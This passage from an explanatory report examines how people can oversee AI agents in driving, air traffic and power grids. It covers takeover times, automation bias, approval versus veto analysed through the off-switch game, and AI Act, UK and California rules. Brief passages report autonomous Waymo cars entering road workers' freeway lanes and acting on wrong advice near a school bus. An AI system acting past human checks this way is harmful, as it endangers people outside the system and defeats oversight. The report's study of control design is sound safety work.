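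Drivers need time to act after taking over, so 7 seconds can be too short even though the average takeover time is 2.72 seconds. One study in the review found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a set rate. As an illustration, a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale has the same average. If takeover times followed that distribution, about one driver in 60 would need more than 7 seconds just to take over, and a third would have less than 4 seconds left afterwards.

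However, drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in each situation and add a buffer, but they say this approach still needs testing.

Operators can also lose track of what an automated system is doing. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students did three half-hour sessions of a simulated air traffic control task in which they had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. The automation resolved these conflicts by itself for half of the students. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided whether to act. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

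When the automation missed a conflict, students whose system normally acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, so the delay is the clearer result. A 12-second delay matters little to an engineer with half an hour to study a problem, but a driver may have only 7 seconds in total.

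The students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they felt more tired than usual or felt their workload was heavier. Professional controllers might do better. But this automation failed on one conflict in five, so the students had much more reason to stay alert than an operator whose agent fails once a month.

People also accept wrong advice that they could have corrected. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

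Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Where experts did tasks from their own work, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. We therefore can't assume that grid engineers approve everything an agent proposes, but a company that gives them too many proposals and too little time puts them in much the same position as the online workers.

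Automation bias changes the value of waiting for the person in the off-switch game, because she then errs mostly by approving harmful actions. Suppose she allows every helpful action and catches a fraction d of the harmful ones. Waiting for her is worth 2 + 4d, minus the loss from delay. If she approves everything, d is zero and the result is the same as having no override, except for the delay.

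The evidence that supervisors lose their skills is thinner. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a system could improve results now while weakening people's ability to work unaided, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure such a loss in drivers or operators. The students in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues reacted more slowly, but they had practised by hand the same day, so the cause was probably reduced attention rather than lost skill. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* reports that its researchers know of no standard method for evaluating the systems that assist operators in energy control rooms. Without one, a grid company will find it hard to tell whether its operators are getting worse at supervising.

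### Approval, veto, exceptions and limits

A designer can give people control in several ways, which differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

| Form of control | What the person does | If she doesn't respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before action | Allows or rejects each proposal | The agent doesn't act |
| Veto within a time limit | Stops the actions she objects to | The agent acts |
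| Supervision by exception | Helps when the agent asks | The agent waits or takes a safe default action |
| Operating limits | Decides in advance where and when the agent may act | The limits stay in force |

Whether approval or a veto is better depends on how bad an unchecked action could be. Suppose an engineer has time to examine half of an agent's proposals and judges those perfectly. With the numbers from the off-switch game, requiring her approval is worth 3 points per proposal on average, because the agent drops the half she doesn't examine. Giving her a veto is worth 4, because the agent carries out that half, and those actions are worth 2 points each on average. But if a harmful action loses 100 points instead of 10, an unchecked action is worth −34 on average, so a veto is worth −14, while approval is still worth 3.

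A veto therefore suits actions that usually help and do limited damage when they go wrong, while approval is better for actions that could be disastrous. Approval loses this advantage if the engineer approves the other half unread to clear her list, since the agent then carries out the same actions as it would under a veto. Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than approving it.

Approval takes time even when the plans are simple. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* describes a small pilot in which people told robots what they wanted in ordinary language, then approved or rejected a list of steps. All 14 plans ran only after approval, and the process took 198 seconds on average, compared with about 300 for planning by hand. Participants reported a low workload. These results are encouraging for tasks that allow a few minutes' delay, but they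 don't show whether participants would have noticed a dangerous plan.

Supervision by exception uses little of people's attention, so one person can look after many machines. But the agent has to recognise that it needs help, and a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't ask for help with it. Many agents may also need help at once. If one remote assistant looks after 30 cars, and each needs a minute of help once an hour, she is busy half the time. If a power cut makes all 30 cars ask at once, the last one waits 29 minutes.

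During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

People set operating limits beforehand, so the limits don't depend on anyone reacting in time. One example is the order that took driverless Waymos off California's freeways. But limits also rule out trips that would have gone well, and someone has to foresee the danger, or learn of it from earlier incidents, before setting them.

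For decisions that take seconds, people should rely mainly on operating limits and a safe default action. Under the illustrative distribution above, about a third of drivers would not start to steer or brake in time if their car gave them three seconds to veto a lane change. Supervision by exception can help if the car has already reached a safe state and can wait for a person's answer. This supervision did not protect the children in Austin, where a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

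When a decision takes minutes or longer, people can realistically approve an action before the AI system takes it. A power grid operator, for example, can compare switching plans for the next day and reject one without endangering anyone. The same grid may need both human approval and preset limits. An operator can review a plan to split a substation, but engineers need to set limits in advance for a controller that corrects the voltage every few seconds.

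### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses this duty and calls the Act's recognition of human fallibility vague. Awareness may also be a weak remedy. In the experiment with 2,784 people, the effort of making a correction affected whether people made it, and a warning doesn't reduce that effort.

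Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management of road traffic and the supply of electricity. A learned controller for traffic lights or for protecting power lines could therefore fall under Article 14. The EU has separate rules for approving vehicles, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars. However, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles.

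The oversight duties for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until the duties apply, a European grid company that installs a learned agent has to decide for itself, or under other laws, how much control its operators keep.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government must also write safety principles. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), these aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with these cars than without them. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the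 Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A careful driver also stops for police, so a car that usually drives well but ignores an officer's signal would be hard to call careful and competent. The amount of protection will depend on the detailed principles. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026, with consultation closing on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. One draft principle would require cars to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code.

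California has gone furthest in giving override powers to people outside the car. Under rules the state's DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of being notified (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must also give emergency workers access to a manual override and answer their calls within 30 seconds. According to the State Assembly's briefing, the requirement for a dedicated emergency line applies from 1 July 2026, and the staff who answer must know the car's situation. The 30-second limit would prevent another 53-minute hold if companies employ enough people to handle a citywide blackout.

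The DMV used to be able only to suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also limit the size of a fleet or restrict where, when, how fast and in what weather it operates. These smaller measures make it easier to act early, because the regulator no longer has to choose between shutting down a service and relying on the company's cooperation.

Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to send a manufacturer a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). According to the Assembly's briefing, the rules specify no penalty for a notice and leave it unclear what the DMV may do about one.

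The rules also cover people who help the cars from a distance. A remote driver controls the car in real time, while a remote assistant gives it information or advice. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that only remote drivers need a dedicated permit, though assistants must hold a driving licence. But the error in Austin showed that an assistant's advice can be as dangerous as bad steering. The State Assembly notes that the rules limit working hours only for remote drivers of heavy vehicles. Since the students in the air traffic experiment missed more conflicts when they were tired, there is a good case for limiting the hours of all remote drivers and assistants.

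### Supervisors who only take the blame

A company can satisfy a demand for human oversight by putting someone in charge who has little real control. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shifts her attention and confidence and shapes her judgement. Her main function may then be to take the blame when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent sends an engineer ten proposals an hour and each takes ten minutes to check. She can check at most six, so if she answers all ten, she approves or rejects at least four without reading them. If she approves a proposal she hasn't read and it causes a blackout, the records will show that she approved it.

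The evidence supports the usual view that a supervisor needs enough time, the right information and real authority. Drivers need time to understand the traffic as well as to grab the wheel, and an engineer who lacks the agent's sensor readings can make a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong. Real authority means that a supervisor can refuse without fearing for her job. If her employer judges her by how rarely she delays the agent, her authority is only formal. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

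A company can test whether the conditions are enough by occasionally giving supervisors a simulated harmful proposal. In the off-switch example, a supervisor who catches nine harmful actions in ten raises the average from 2 points to 5.6, while one who catches one in ten raises it only to 2.4. If the delay from each check takes away half a point, the second supervisor makes the results slightly worse than having no override. The company should then reduce her workload or change the form of control before blaming her for what she missed.

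On the road, a supervisor often can't be given enough time to intervene. The company that designed and deployed the system should then be responsible, and California's notices already go to the manufacturer instead of the passenger. Even a good supervisor may do little to protect people outside the system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that part of the central question is whether the people subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. The road workers on California's freeways could not stop the Waymos that entered their lanes. They depended on the DMV, which barred the cars only after repeated incidents.
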